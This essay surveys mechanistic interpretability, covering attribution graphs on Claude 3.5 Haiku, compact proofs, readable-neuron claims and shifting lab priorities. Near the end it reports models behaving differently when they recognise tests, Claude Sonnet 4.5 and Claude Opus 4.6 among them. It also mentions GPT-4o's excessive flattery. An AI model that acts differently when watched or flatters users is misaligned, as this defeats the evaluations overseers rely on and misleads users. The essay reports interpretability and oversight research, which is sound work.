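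Networks trained on the same task often have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A list of one network's components can't explain this similarity. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents a network that solves a similar task without moving along fixed points. The network has some unstable fixed points, but doesn't use them directly to remember the evidence. Researchers can't infer the dynamics from the task, so they have to examine each network. Fixed points also don't identify which weights to change to correct a particular mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore hold that patterns across populations of units and patterns over time need further evidence, just as circuits do, before they support a claim about the mechanism.

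The method is hard to apply to transformers because each layer normally has its own weights, so there is no single F to apply repeatedly. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that the internal states of language models oscillate during reasoning instead of moving smoothly towards attractors, regardless of the subject or the model's size. It suggests that this happens because transformers alternate between attention and blocks of ordinary units. If so, the oscillation reflects the general architecture of transformers and reveals little about how one of them solves a given problem.

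### A theory of training

Another approach is to study the process that produces a network instead of the finished network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. The theory would use mathematics to predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's error, from the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

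Theory has succeeded in explaining how to set the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. The best learning rate normally falls as networks get wider. With a rescaling derived from theory, it stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Other results are still only empirical laws, such as the finding that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. If the loss were proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of weights, a model with ten times as many weights would have a loss about 21 per cent lower. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponent, so the law still needs explaining, as Balmer's formula for hydrogen once did.

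Even a complete theory of this kind would mostly give etiological explanations, which concern how a network came to be as it is. It could explain why differently built image generators produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which a list of each network's parts could not do alone. It would not explain how a particular network predicts which name comes next in a sentence. Jamie Simon and colleagues accept this, comparing learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They hope their theory will show when interpretability researchers can assume, for instance, that a circuit occupies only some of a network's components or that complex computations consist of simpler ones. Whether gradient descent favours separable parts is one such question, and examining trained networks one at a time is a slow way to answer it.

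### Whether networks are too complex

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott see much less value in looking for parts. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They add that a compressed explanation would leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

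They add that the field has a poor record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses for one task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after finding that the autoencoders detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline.

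The weather analogy supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Meteorologists explain storms by fronts and air masses rather than molecules, but these are still parts, only larger. The argument about compression assumes that an explanation must cover everything a model does, but mechanistic explanations cover one phenomenon at a time. Nanda and colleagues found a short, accurate description of a network that does modular addition, though that is only one small task. The warning about unusual cases applies to any explanation that researchers have tested only on typical inputs.

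Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite premise, hypothesising that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small as evidence that some apparently complex behaviours divide into smaller mechanisms, but acknowledges a large gap between that model and the most advanced ones.

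In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the general view that networks are too complex to interpret. He points out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists haven't given up on studying. This is a reason to try, but the microprocessor experiment showed that complete access doesn't reveal a system's parts. Potts also concedes that interpretability has done little for safety so far. For instance, when GPT-4o became excessively flattering, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without identifying any circuit.

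Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns. They note that models often keep their overall behaviour even when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single components matter less than their organisation. With representation engineering, researchers can detect and change a trait without knowing how the network computes it. But to learn why the pattern appears on one input and not on another, they have to trace how the network's parts produce it.

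## How much of a language model has been explained by its parts

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers at Anthropic use to trace the parts of a language model one prompt at a time. A companion paper applies it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose arrows show how much each node contributes to later nodes and to the next token.

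### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place, whereas a transcoder imitates what the network's blocks of ordinary units do. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the block in that layer and in all later ones:

a_ℓ = g(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

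Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations, and g sets values below a threshold to zero. E and D are weight matrices, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the block's output. Training rewards accurate approximation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

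A replacement model uses the features in place of the real blocks. The replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.

Errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between each block's real output and its imitation as an error term. They also copy the attention weights and the divisors used in layer normalisation from the original run and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

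With those quantities fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, and the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t.

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.4, s contributes 0.8. Suppose another feature contributes 0.3 and an error term contributes 0.2. The total is 1.3, of which about 15 per cent is unexplained. Error terms have no arrows leading into them, so a path traced back to one stops there.

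Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, counting all the paths that lead to it. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features by hand if they play the same role on this prompt. In one example, the model abbreviates the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", and researchers group three features for the word "digital" because their only relevant role is to supply a D.

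Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of a group's activations and checking whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report on the website Neuronpedia that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended this work.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

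When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several paths working in parallel. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and one arrives at roughly 92. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying a digit.

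The features for particular pairs of digits looked odd at first, since one feature for "the sum ends in 5" would seem simpler. But a unit that adds up separate contributions from two digits can't detect their sum in one step. If p(a, b) is the unit's input for the digits a and b, then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and the features for pairs of digits provide it.

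Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features did the opposite. This double dissociation is better evidence than those in the microprocessor because the researchers had predicted it from the connections.

The exact answers fit less well. Without "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, which has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Without "ends in 9", it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The simple explanation based on size doesn't predict 98, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. The experiments therefore support the division into paths more strongly than they support any account of how the paths combine.

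Addition is also an unusually easy case, because the researchers could test every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled some features when they had only examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for 6 + 9 as one for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature related to refusing requests, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to catch.

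### How much the graphs cover

Only about a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas, a set of online notes on the Anthropic papers. *Circuit Tracing* itself gives several narrower measures:

| Measure | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in imitating the blocks' outputs | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Same next token with all blocks replaced | 18-layer model | 50% of test prompts |
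| Input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms | One example graph | 80% |
| Influence on the output that traces back to the prompt | The same graph | 61% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects | Pairs of features | 0.72 |

The 61 per cent is lower than the 80 per cent because the losses compound at each step along a path. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from known sources, only 64 per cent of the influence can be traced back two steps, and 51 per cent three steps. The example graph had already been pruned in the usual way, and the simplified diagrams that people read leave out much more.

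These figures measure how well the features substitute for the blocks on prompts resembling the training text. A feature can reduce the error without anyone understanding it, so none of the figures is the share of a language model that anyone has explained.

### Do the graphs count as mechanistic explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesise that networks contain explanations that people can extract. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

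A model-level explanation concerns the trained network itself, not its training or the product built around it. Attribution graphs are model-level explanations, but each covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts, and found most of them hard to understand, partly because of interference weights. When they kept only the features active during addition, most of the connections made sense.

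An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, rather than to whatever gives people a feeling of understanding. The graphs meet this standard less well, because their features belong to the transcoder. When the model completes an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer shows a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model has a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other, the graph hides it. In another test, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Interventions on features in the original model have roughly the expected effects, so the features correspond to something in it, though not necessarily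 to separate parts.

A causal-mechanistic explanation has to follow the steps from cause to effect without gaps, and the main gap here is in attention. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later contains the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the head attended to it, because the method takes the attention weights from the model without explaining them. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and picks 1945 from three options, the graph shows only that it chose option B because B was marked as correct. It leaves out how Haiku recognised the correct option, which is the step that needed explaining.

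The graphs have other gaps. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know what switched those features off, but they have to guess which inactive features to add to the graph.

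Falsifiability is the criterion the graphs meet best, since every arrow predicts the result of an intervention. But the tests are coarse, because the researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. When they disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

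The addition graph supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hypothesis for one task. The failures don't refute it, because an explanation might exist that the transcoder can't extract. The hypothesis is therefore much harder to test than any single graph.

### Readable neurons

One possible response is to go back to the network's own units. In 2023, researchers who rated the neurons of a one-layer language model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, gives very different figures. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. (A pole is one side of a neuron, which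 can have positive or negative activations.)

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers mistook the effects of neurons' growth for disorder. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things. Cammarata also reports that architectural improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 easy to interpret, without changing the training data or model size. On this view, superposition was the wrong explanation for that network's confusing neurons.

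If this holds up, explanations could use the network's own parts, which would remove much of the worry about transcoders. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related result from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9 per cent in a model that uses only some of its units at each token. Removing those activations would leave far fewer interactions to trace.

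But the 90 per cent is a share of the neurons rather than of the computation. Cammarata acknowledges that it also depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. A list of accurately labelled neurons, like a list of the enzymes in yeast, leaves out how the parts work together.

### Proofs as a stricter test

Ablations test an explanation on average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy without trying every input, and that a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

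They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 5, 10, 11 and 12 receive roughly 0.01, 6, 21 and 73 per cent of it. This explanation is excellent by ordinary standards. For example, removing the effect of the numbers' positions on attention left the average accuracy practically unchanged.

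A proof in their sense consists of a computation that takes the network's weights and returns a number b, and a general argument that, whatever the weights, the network's accuracy is at least the b computed from them. Since the argument is short, the number of arithmetic operations in the computation is a good measure of the proof's length.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that the network's output is built from separate paths: one chooses where to attend, one copies, and one bypasses the head. It then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other, and it assumes the least favourable order. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

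| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. A proof that runs every input treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, which leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained. The shortest proof in the table leaves about 2¹³. Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones relied on more understanding of the network, and explanations that fitted the network more closely gave tighter bounds.

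The bound falls to 70 per cent because a proof, unlike mean ablation, has to cover the case where whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most damaging values possible. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. Without one technique for bounding the errors, a proof of about the same length established only 34.9 per cent. Gross and colleagues call such errors, which have no structure anyone can find, a key obstacle.

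Later work extended the approach to modular addition and to operations in which order can matter, such as combining rearrangements of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of the same networks. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones. Researchers had lacked such a way to compare explanations when many algorithms fitted one network equally well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any causal-mechanistic explanation because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

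The method is still far from being usable on language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand, and leaves turning its own analysis into a formal proof to later work. A weak bound is also hard to interpret, because the explanation may be poor or the part it leaves out may be harmless in a way that nobody can prove. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore strong evidence of understanding, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it.

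### What the laboratories now aim for

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges methods by measurable results. It was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders made large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and models had begun to use tools and reason at length, which makes their algorithms more complicated.

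Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders. The result shows that partial understanding can be useful, but full understanding may still be possible, and Google DeepMind says that work towards it should continue as one bet among several.

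*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends that bet. It argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, especially in future models that differ from today's. As evidence of progress, it notes that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has about two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It proposes a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, as the next goal, but concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests its author can think of.

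One reader replied that complete understanding is unattainable even for one question about a model, because a perfect answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Self-repair makes this a practical worry too. The reader also asks what still separates the ambitious approach from the pragmatic one if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of simpler methods. The two sides may disagree mostly about how long to wait for results, and less about what is known. OpenAI may be hedging too. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, it has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

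Anthropic has moved in Google DeepMind's direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to explain networks fully in terms of interpretable components and their interactions. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, and partial ones have become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less.

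The team has had more success translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools of this kind, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Even a correct description of what an activation represents can leave open how the earlier layers produced it, which is what an attribution graph is meant to show.
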